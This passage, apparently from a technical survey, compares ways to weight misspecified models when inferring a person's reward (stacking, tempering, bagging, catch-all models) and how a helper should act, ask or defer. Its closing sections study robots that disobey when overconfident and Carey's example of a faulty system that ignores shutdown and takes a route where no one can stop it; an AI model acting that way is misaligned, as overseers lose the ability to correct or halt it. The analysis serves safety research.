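Yao and colleagues also applied stacking to real choices by 3,020 households in Bangladesh, which had arsenic in their wells and had decided whether to switch to a safer one. Eight models related the decision to distance, arsenic level and other factors. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves and 0.09 to the simplest model, which is a special case of the flexible one. At very short distances from a safe well, the flexible model predicted that switching would drop as distance grew. Yao and colleagues put this down to such curves fluctuating at the edge of the data, and mixing in the simple model made the drop slightly flatter. The 0.09 weight is useful as a correction, but it would be odd to read it as the probability that the simple model is true.

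Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. By that standard, a bias model with a dozen unknown rewards would need at least 60 choices, and many applications have fewer.

Reichelt and colleagues used stacking to reweight the branches of probabilistic programs. In their version of the regression with 15 predictors, the ordinary weights often collapsed onto one branch, and onto different branches in different datasets. The resulting predictions were worse than those from equal weights, and stacking predicted better than either. When one branch was clearly better than its rival, both methods selected it, and the ordinary weights did slightly better. Stacking added little computing time. In a study of radon in American houses, inference took 700 seconds and stacking took 0.2 seconds.

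They also tried weights based on PAC-Bayes theory, which gives bounds on how badly a predictor can do on new data. This method subtracts a penalty from the stacking score when the weights move away from equal. The penalty should guard against overfitting, but in their tests no penalty strength beat plain stacking, and a strong penalty made predictions worse.

A designer who doesn't want to write the library by hand could have a language model write it. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate programs from a description of each task, then kept the ones that ran. The three tasks were to predict American counties' yearly losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes. Bayesian averaging put at least 0.998 of the weight on one program for each task, while stacking divided it, for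 example 0.59 to 0.41 for floods. The two methods predicted about equally well, but with 20 counties to learn from and 10 to test on, only a large difference could have been detected. Bhide and colleagues note that more evenly spread weights aren't necessarily a correct measure of uncertainty.

Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, give some theoretical support for these good results. They show that for linear and logistic regression, stacking eventually predicts at least as well as the best single model in the list. But the best mixture can still predict poorly, because its predictions always lie between those of the models it combines. This can happen when each model includes only one bias, since a real person may have several that act together. In the running example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and someone who thinks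 L arrives one time in four both choose S with probability 0.68 under reward A. A person with both biases chooses S with probability 0.84, but any mixture of the two models still predicts 0.68.

### Tempered posteriors

Tempering keeps Bayes' rule but makes each choice count for less. It raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below one:

P(R, m, φ | D) ∝ P(D | R, m, φ)^η × P(R, m, φ)

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 gives the prior. The power η applies to the likelihood of each combination of reward, bias model and parameters before any averaging. Raising the marginal likelihoods to the power η after averaging gives a different answer.

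With η = 0.1, the odds of 400 to one against the habitual person's true reward shrink to less than two to one. The odds also vary much less between datasets, so neither model is likely to get a probability above 0.99. But tempering only delays the collapse, and after 10,000 choices the expected odds are back to 400 to one.

Tempering is exactly right when the models' only fault is that they count the same evidence several times. For example, the person who makes one decision and repeats it for four lunches makes only 250 decisions in 1,000 choices, and setting η = 1/4 makes the likelihood count each decision once. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes a similar case, in which the data are noisier than the model assumes. The ideal power is then the assumed variance divided by the true variance, which is unknown. In the paper's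 simulations, all the methods for estimating the power did well when the model was only mildly wrong.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, choose the power with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

1. List some candidate powers, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each power, go through the data in order, computing the tempered posterior from the data so far.
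3. At each point, calculate the expected log loss from drawing one explanation at random from this posterior and using it alone to predict the next data point.
4. Add up the losses and choose the power with the smallest total.

Step 3 draws one explanation at random, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring would average the explanations' predictions first. An average can predict well even if every explanation in it is bad. Grünwald and van Ommen found that scoring the average tends to pick a power close to one, which leaves the problem unsolved. Scoring single draws penalises a posterior that stays spread over explanations with conflicting predictions.

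In Grünwald and van Ommen's main example, the true relationship is a flat line. About half the data points lie exactly on it and the rest are scattered around it, but the models assume equal noise everywhere. With 100 data points and polynomials of up to degree 50, the ordinary posterior fitted a wiggly curve and predicted badly. SafeBayes raised the likelihood to a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the noise was equal everywhere, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayesian inference. Grünwald and van Ommen say it is still unclear how often real data cause this problem. Data on human choices could well cause it, since people are careful about some decisions and careless about others.

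SafeBayes might not choose a small power for the habitual person. The Boltzmann model predicts her choices better than the discounting model does, so the expected loss of a single model drawn from the posterior is lowest when all the weight is on the Boltzmann model, which has the wrong reward.

Even for prediction, the power used to temper the likelihood often matters little. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that with a moderate amount of data, a wide range of powers gives almost identical predictions, whether or not the model is right. Tempering can still help in small samples. Their proof assumes that the posterior narrows to a single best explanation, and they say it's unclear what happens when the data can't determine one. This is the situation in a library with observationally equivalent pairs. Tempering can't change the relative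 odds within such a pair, because the likelihood ratio is one, and one raised to any power is still one.

### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, leave Bayes' rule alone and change the data. They use the bootstrap to draw a new dataset from the original one, so that some choices appear several times and others not at all. They compute the models' posterior probabilities from the new dataset, repeat this about 100 times, and average the results:

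bagged weight of m = (1/B) × Σ_b P(m | D_b)

where D_b is the b-th resampled dataset and B is the number of them.

The weights become more stable because the resampled datasets differ from each other roughly as fresh datasets would. The log odds for the habitual person vary so much that many resamples strongly favour the Boltzmann model and some strongly favour the discounting model. If she chose S 600 times in 1,000, the average weight of the Boltzmann model is about 0.69 instead of nearly 1. That average exceeds 0.99 in about 4% of datasets, compared with 54% under the ordinary posterior.

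Huggins and Miller prove that bagging also prevents the collapse onto one of two equally wrong models, like those of the fair coin. If each resample is as large as the original dataset, the bagged weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resample's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but not too quickly, the weight converges to one half. This happens because the original dataset favors one model by chance. In a resample of M choices, that lean grows in proportion to M, while the random variation from resampling grows in proportion to √M, so the variation outweighs the lean when M is small enough.

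For N data points, they recommend resamples of size N^0.95, or N^0.75 if the models are badly wrong and there is plenty of data. With 1,000 choices, each resample would contain about 708 or 178 choices, and the Boltzmann model's weight would be 0.66 or 0.58. The drawback is that the weights also stay further from 0 and 1 when one of the models is right.

One test used genetic data from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus. Under the ordinary posterior, different models of how sequences change often gave sets of probable family trees with almost no overlap. With bagging, the overlap was typically 30% to 50%.

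Reichelt and colleagues object that bagging is slow, because each resample needs its own inference. This matters less for a finite library, where a resample only changes how many times each stored probability is counted. The theory covers only independent data, which is a harder problem. For the person who repeats each decision four times, a designer should resample whole decisions, keeping the four repeats together. Huggins and Miller suggest resampling blocks of data in such cases, but leave the theory to future work.

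Bagging can also widen the uncertainty about a parameter within one model, as *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) proposes. If we fit a Boltzmann model to the habitual person and let L take any value, the ordinary 95% interval for L runs from about 2.9 to 3.4. Bagging widens it to about 2.8 to 3.6, which still excludes the true value of 10.

### Enlarging the library

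All these methods weight the same wrong models without changing them. Yao and colleagues would prefer, where possible, to build one larger model that contains the separate ones, with informative priors to keep it stable. But it is hard to know what to add. Reichelt and colleagues note that the radon models had already been through several rounds of improvement, and that there was no clear next step.

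A posterior predictive check can help find what is missing. The designer draws explanations from the posterior, simulates new behaviour from each, and compares some feature of it with the real behaviour. The check can only find problems that affect the chosen feature. Once L is adjustable, the simulations match the habitual person's overall rate of choosing S. They would also match how often she repeats her last choice, since her habit acts independently each time. The mismatch appears in how much her rate of choosing S changes when L becomes more valuable, and checking this requires data from more than one situation.

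Huggins and Miller propose a more automatic check that compares the variance of an estimate with and without bagging. If the model is right and the resamples are full size, bagging should double the variance. It does so for the habitual person and an adjustable L, so this check would also reveal no problem.

A catch-all model allows for the library being incomplete, without specifying how, by making broad predictions that don't depend on the reward. One version treats every rate of choosing S from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the person chooses S 600 times in 1,000, that result is more than 40,000 times as likely under the catch-all model as under the Boltzmann model. Even if the catch-all model's prior probability is 1%, its posterior probability is above 0.99. The probability of reward A returns to about one half, its starting value, so the observer learns nothing about the reward but is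 no longer confidently wrong.

If the person really were a Boltzmann chooser with reward B and chose S 680 times, the data would favour the Boltzmann model over the catch-all by about 27 to one, so including the catch-all would do little harm. With enough data, however, the catch-all outweighs every model that is even slightly wrong. If the true rate were 0.66 and a model with the right reward predicted 0.68, a catch-all with the same prior weight would overtake that model after about 4,000 choices. The observer would then discard a nearly correct model and the information about the reward that came with it.

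A learned correction keeps the bias model and adds an adjustable term for whatever it gets wrong. For example, we could add a number c to the log odds of choosing S:

log odds of S = 0.5 × (4 − value of L) + c

Reward A fits the habitual person's rate exactly when c = 3.41, and reward B does when c = −0.34, so the prior on c decides between them. A bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1 favours reward B by about 300 to one, because B needs the smaller correction. With a spread of 10, the odds are almost even. Adding the correction has improved the fit but left the reward less determined.

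Adding a more specific model can work better. Suppose the designer suspects a habit and adds a model in which the person takes S automatically some fraction of the time and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula. At first, any value of L above 3.2 fits with a suitable strength of habit. If L then becomes worth 6 more and her rate of choosing S barely moves, the explanation with no habit fails, since it predicts a rate of 0.07. Weak habits fail too, but once L is clearly the better option, her rate gives little evidence of how much better it is.

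### Comparing the methods

The habitual person, whose true reward is A, made 1,000 choices, 600 of them S. The table shows the results of applying the methods to the two original models and these choices. The last column covers repeated sets of 1,000 choices.

| Method | Predicted rate of S | Weight on reward B | Datasets where one reward gets over 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 0.68 | 0.998 | 71% |
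| Stacking | 0.60 | 0.56 | Almost none |
| Tempering, η = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Almost none |
| Bagging, full-size resamples | 0.62 | 0.69 | About 4% |
| Adding a catch-all, prior 1% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Under 1% |

Stacking and the catch-all model predict best, and every alternative to ordinary averaging is far more stable. None of them identifies reward A, because the inattentive person with reward B would make the same choices and produce the same table. For her, the ordinary weights would be closest to the truth. If the two kinds of person were equally common, the right probability for each reward would be one half. These methods can make an observer less overconfident, but distinguishing the two people requires evidence from another situation.

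A brief search found no study that tested stacking, tempering or bagging on reward inference. Such a test could simulate people with a bias missing from the library. It would have to score the inferred rewards as well as the predicted actions, because in one of Shah and colleagues' comparisons, the method that predicted actions better inferred a much worse reward.

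## Choosing actions when several explanations remain

A helper may have to choose for someone before it is clear what she wants. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the explanations that remain.

### Acting on the expected reward

Let p be the probability of reward A. In the running example, the expected value of L is

10p + 2.5(1 − p) = 2.5 + 7.5p

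which is more than 4, the value of S, whenever p is above 0.2. The threshold is low because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Giving her S when she has reward A loses 6, and giving her L when she has reward B loses only 1.5.

As a result, much of the earlier disagreement about priors does not affect the helper's action. After 100 choices, the probability of reward A equalled the observer's prior on hyperbolic discounting. Any prior above 0.2 now leads to the same action, L, and a prior of exactly 0.2 gives a tie. In the five-model library, weights between 0.1 and 0.4 gave reward A a probability anywhere from 0.22 to 0.78. What she wants remains uncertain across that range, but all of it is above the threshold, so the helper picks L. The prior on k can still change the action. A range of 0 to 2 gave reward A a probability of 0.23, so the helper picks L, while a range of 0 to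 20 gave 0.03, so the helper picks S.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers a person's reward from her orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They proved that when each decision is independent of the next, the robot does best by treating the average reward under its posterior as the true one. The spread of the posterior affects the robot's action only if the robot can learn more before acting or follows a rule that penalises uncertainty.

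### When it is worth asking

If the helper could find out the true reward first, it would give L under reward A and S under reward B. The value of learning the reward is the expected gain over acting now:

10p + 4(1 − p) − max(4, 2.5 + 7.5p)

| Probability of reward A | Best action without asking | Value of learning the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | S | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | Either | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | L | 0.75 |
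| 0.8 | L | 0.30 |

The helper is most uncertain about the reward when p is 0.5, but learning it is most valuable when p is 0.2, where the choice of action is most in doubt. If the time and annoyance of a question reduce the benefit to the person by 0.5, the helper should ask when p is between about 0.08 and 0.67. So an observer at 0.5 should ask and an observer at 0.8 should give her L without asking, although both would give her L if they couldn't ask. If the helper will make the same choice for her a hundred times, the answer is worth a hundred times as much but the time and annoyance stay the same, so both should ask.

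Real answers are less reliable than this. If the helper asks whether she wishes she had chosen L, then under the probabilities assumed earlier, a yes raises p from 0.5 to 0.78 and a no lowers it to 0.27. Both are above 0.2, so the helper gives her L either way, and the question has no value even though it provides 0.19 bits of information about the reward. If p starts at 0.2, the same question is worth 0.6, because the helper's action then depends on the answer. A system that chooses questions by expected information gain should also check whether any answer could change its action.

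There is a general result behind these calculations. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967:

Σ (probability of each answer) × (best expected value after that answer) ≥ best expected value now

Free information can't make the decision worse on average, because the helper can always ignore it. This theorem assumes that the helper maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real systems will meet the second condition, since exact updating is intractable in general.

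### Putting rewards on a common scale

Averaging only makes sense if a unit of value means the same thing under every explanation. It does in the running example, because S is always worth 4 and β is always 0.5. Rewards inferred under separate bias models may have no common unit, because scaling up the rewards has the same effect on behaviour as raising β.

Suppose nobody knows what S is worth, and the Boltzmann model uses a β of 0.05. The choices that fitted reward B now fit a reward in which S is worth 40 and L is worth 25. The order of her preferences and the model's probability stay the same, but S is now worth 15 more than L instead of 1.5 more. If the hyperbolic model keeps its old scale, the threshold for giving her L rises from 0.2 to 0.71. A helper with p at 0.5 would switch from L to S because of an arbitrary choice of units.

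A system that acts on one best-fitting reward avoids this, since rescaling a single reward doesn't change which action is best. Milli and colleagues proved that when their robot uses the best-fitting reward, it takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes. A robot that averages over the posterior can change its actions, because the noise level determines how far the orders outweigh the prior. But a single best-fitting reward can't represent a tie between explanations, so using one is a poor solution when the problem is uncertainty about which explanation is right.

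To average over the explanations, the designer has to decide what they should have in common. Each option in the table below preserves the order of her preferences under each reward.

| Held equal across explanations | Threshold for giving L | Explanations that count for more |
|---|---|---|
| The value of S (compared with getting nothing) | 0.20 | Those in which other things are worth much more than S |
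| The value of L (compared with getting nothing) | 0.50 | Those in which other things are worth much more than L |
| The gap between the best and worst option | 0.50 | Those in which she is nearly indifferent |
| The total value of the options | 0.35 | Those in which few options are worth having |

Equalising the gap between each reward's best and worst options makes a slight preference count as much as a strong one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses this kind of adjustment to compare driving environments whose highest and lowest possible rewards differ. When it is used to choose an action, though, adding an option that nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose getting nothing becomes a third option, worth 0 under both rewards. The value of p above which the helper chooses L then falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so at p = 0.45 the helper switches from S to L.

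Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. They note that the average reward then shrinks as the number of states and actions grows, so any limit on how suboptimal a person may be has to be rescaled. One of their methods selects the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy; none of their methods averages over the rewards that remain possible. In the running example, with coin-tossing as the baseline, the selection method would choose reward B, because the person chooses S more often than a coin would. That is reasonable for skilled demonstrators, but it assumes that the bias in question here is absent.

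In this example, holding β equal gives the same threshold as holding the value of S equal. It can also give extreme explanations a lot of influence. Someone with k = 10 would have to value L at 77.5 to choose S 68% of the time. If this explanation were the only alternative to reward B, a probability of 0.02 would be enough for the helper to give her L. A prior that makes such large rewards unlikely reduces this influence, so the reward prior affects the action through the size of the rewards as well as their order.

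The best anchor is probably something that none of the biases distorts. In the running example that is S, which arrives immediately and with certainty, so she perceives it at full worth under every model in the library. L is a bad anchor because how she perceives it differs from model to model. Where no good anchor exists, the designer can compute the action under several scales, as with several priors, and treat the decision as unsettled if the resulting actions differ.

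Even one person's preferences may not fit a single scale. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who finds two options incomparable but has to pick one. She may pick differently each time, and a system that assumes one scale will treat the inconsistency as error. Benavoli et al. propose inferring several utility functions at once, so that the system can conclude that neither option is better overall.

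### Cautious rules

Expected reward treats a safe 6 and an even chance of 2 or 10 as equally good. A designer who worries about bad outcomes can subtract a penalty for disagreement between the explanations:

score = average value − λ × standard deviation

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their August 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues show the effect on a small grid. The learner knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the short route to the goal. It sees one demonstration, which doesn't reveal whether the expert would avoid that tile. With average rewards, going through the unknown tile is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so the learner goes through. With a penalty of two standard deviations, going through is worth only 2.7, so it goes round.

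Caution helped less in their larger test, on 100 random grids. They compared policies that maximised the average return over the whole posterior with policies that maximised it over the worst 10%, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. With QVIRL, caution raised the worst-10% score only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. With the more accurate ValueWalk posterior, caution raised the worst-10% score from 59.9 to 62.1 and hardly changed the return under the true reward. A cautious rule relies on the unlikely parts of the posterior, which approximate inference tends to get wrong.

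In the running example with p at 0.5, L has an average value of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 3.75, so its score with λ = 1 is 2.5. S scores 4 because it has the same value under both rewards, so the cautious helper gives her S. Caution raises the threshold on p for giving L from 0.2 to 0.67, which is in the middle of the range that reasonable priors produce. Caution can therefore make the action depend more on the prior.

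Penalising spread also makes the action depend on which option is set to zero, because that option then has no spread and looks safe. Suppose we measure everything relative to L, which is then worth 0 under both rewards, while S is worth −6 under reward A and 1.5 under reward B. Nothing about the person has changed, and the average still favours L when p is above 0.2. But S now has all the spread, so with λ = 1 the helper gives her L unless p is below 0.03.

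*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the same problem for a robot that has to cross terrain its designer didn't foresee. The paper uses worst-case optimisation, which scores a plan only by the least favourable reward in a sample from the posterior, however improbable that reward is. It compares three reference points: the robot's starting state, the typical conditions it met in training, and the other routes it could have taken. Training conditions worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The robot learned to avoid lava that the designer had forgotten to mention, but it would also avoid unexpected things that were valuable, such as a pot of gold.

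A helper's natural reference point is what the person would do without help. With this reference point, if she usually chooses S, a cautious helper keeps giving her S, even though that choice may be the mistake the inference was meant to correct.

Limiting the probable loss, as Bajgar and colleagues do in their work on active learning, avoids the problem of the reference point, because adding a constant to every option under one reward doesn't change how much each option loses compared with the best one. If the limit is 2, giving her L always qualifies, since the most it can lose is 1.5. If the limit is 1 and the helper must meet it with probability 0.95, L qualifies only when p is at least 0.95 and S only when p is at most 0.05. In between, neither action qualifies, so the helper has to ask or accept a looser limit. Losses under different rewards must still be measured on a common scale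 for the limit to apply to all of them.

### Leaving the decision to the person

The helper could also propose L and let her refuse, instead of asking what she wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off. They prove that if the person always approves actions that are good for her and refuses the rest, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad for her. In the running example, when p is 0.5, letting such a person decide is worth 0.75 more than giving her L, the same gain as from learning her reward.

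But the people in this example make mistakes, which is what made the inference hard. If the helper lets the person choose between S and L in the usual situation, she chooses S with probability 0.68 whether she is a hyperbolic discounter with reward A or a Boltzmann chooser with reward B. The expected value of letting her choose is 4.72, compared with 6.25 for giving her L. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that when a person's decision doesn't depend on how good the action is for her, deferring is a random mixture of acting and not acting, so it can't have a higher expected value than the better of the two.

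It helps to change the situation so that her choice depends on her reward. If the helper can make L arrive immediately, the discounter chooses S with probability 0.05 and the Boltzmann chooser does so with probability 0.68. Letting her decide is then worth 6.62, 0.37 more than giving her L. Deference therefore works best in situations that would also distinguish between the explanations.

Even when people judge well, a small rate of misunderstanding can remove the benefit of deferring to them. Neth describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. If its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking it outright is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5, and booking without asking would be better if the assistant misheard her answer more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth adds that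 agents averse to risk or ambiguity may refuse even free information, partly because they give extra weight to the danger of being misled. A cautious decision rule meant to make a system safer can therefore also weaken its reason to ask.

A robot that is certain of the reward has nothing to gain from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot will wait for a person only if it believes she never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for people whose judgement is imperfect. They find that a robot stays under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want, rather than relying on a single best estimate.

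A misspecified library can make the helper this certain without justification. For the habitual person, who values L at 10, ordinary Bayesian averaging favoured reward B by about 400 to one, so the helper gives her S and loses 6 each time. It calculates that learning her reward would gain only about 0.015, so it won't ask her if asking loses more than that. If she objects, the helper changes its action only if her objection is at least about a hundred times more likely under reward A than under reward B. Saying that she wishes she had L is only 3.5 times more likely under A, so the helper would keep giving her S.

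With less confident weights, the helper has a reason to ask again. The catch-all model returned the probability of reward A to one half, which makes learning the reward worth 0.75. Tempering and bagging left that probability at 0.35 and 0.31, which makes learning the reward worth about 1. If the helper couldn't ask, it would give her L under any of these weights. That would be a mistake if she were inattentive and had reward B, but she would lose only 1.5.

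Milli and colleagues found a related problem in simulations of robots that receive orders. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is overconfident. It disobeys more often than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features errs towards obedience and still does better than one that always obeys. They suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and records how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself, given the reward it infers from the order. If this happens too rarely, the robot's model is probably wrong and it should go on obeying. The check could miss a wrong model that fits the orders well, as Boltzmann rationality with an adjustable L fits the habitual person.

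*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why uncertainty inside a wrong model may not help. In one game, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programming error reverses the sign, so the system calculates the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ. The system is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action higher for both values, so nothing the human says about θ can change its decision. When θ is 1, the result is a loss of 50. This happens in one game out of twenty, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the most the human could gain otherwise.

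Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides whether to follow it, because the faulty version predicts a better result from carrying on. Programming the system to obey the command regardless of its beliefs lets the human earn 0.9 per game on average. But in a version of the game where the system can take a route on which no one can give the command, the faulty system takes that route and the loss returns.
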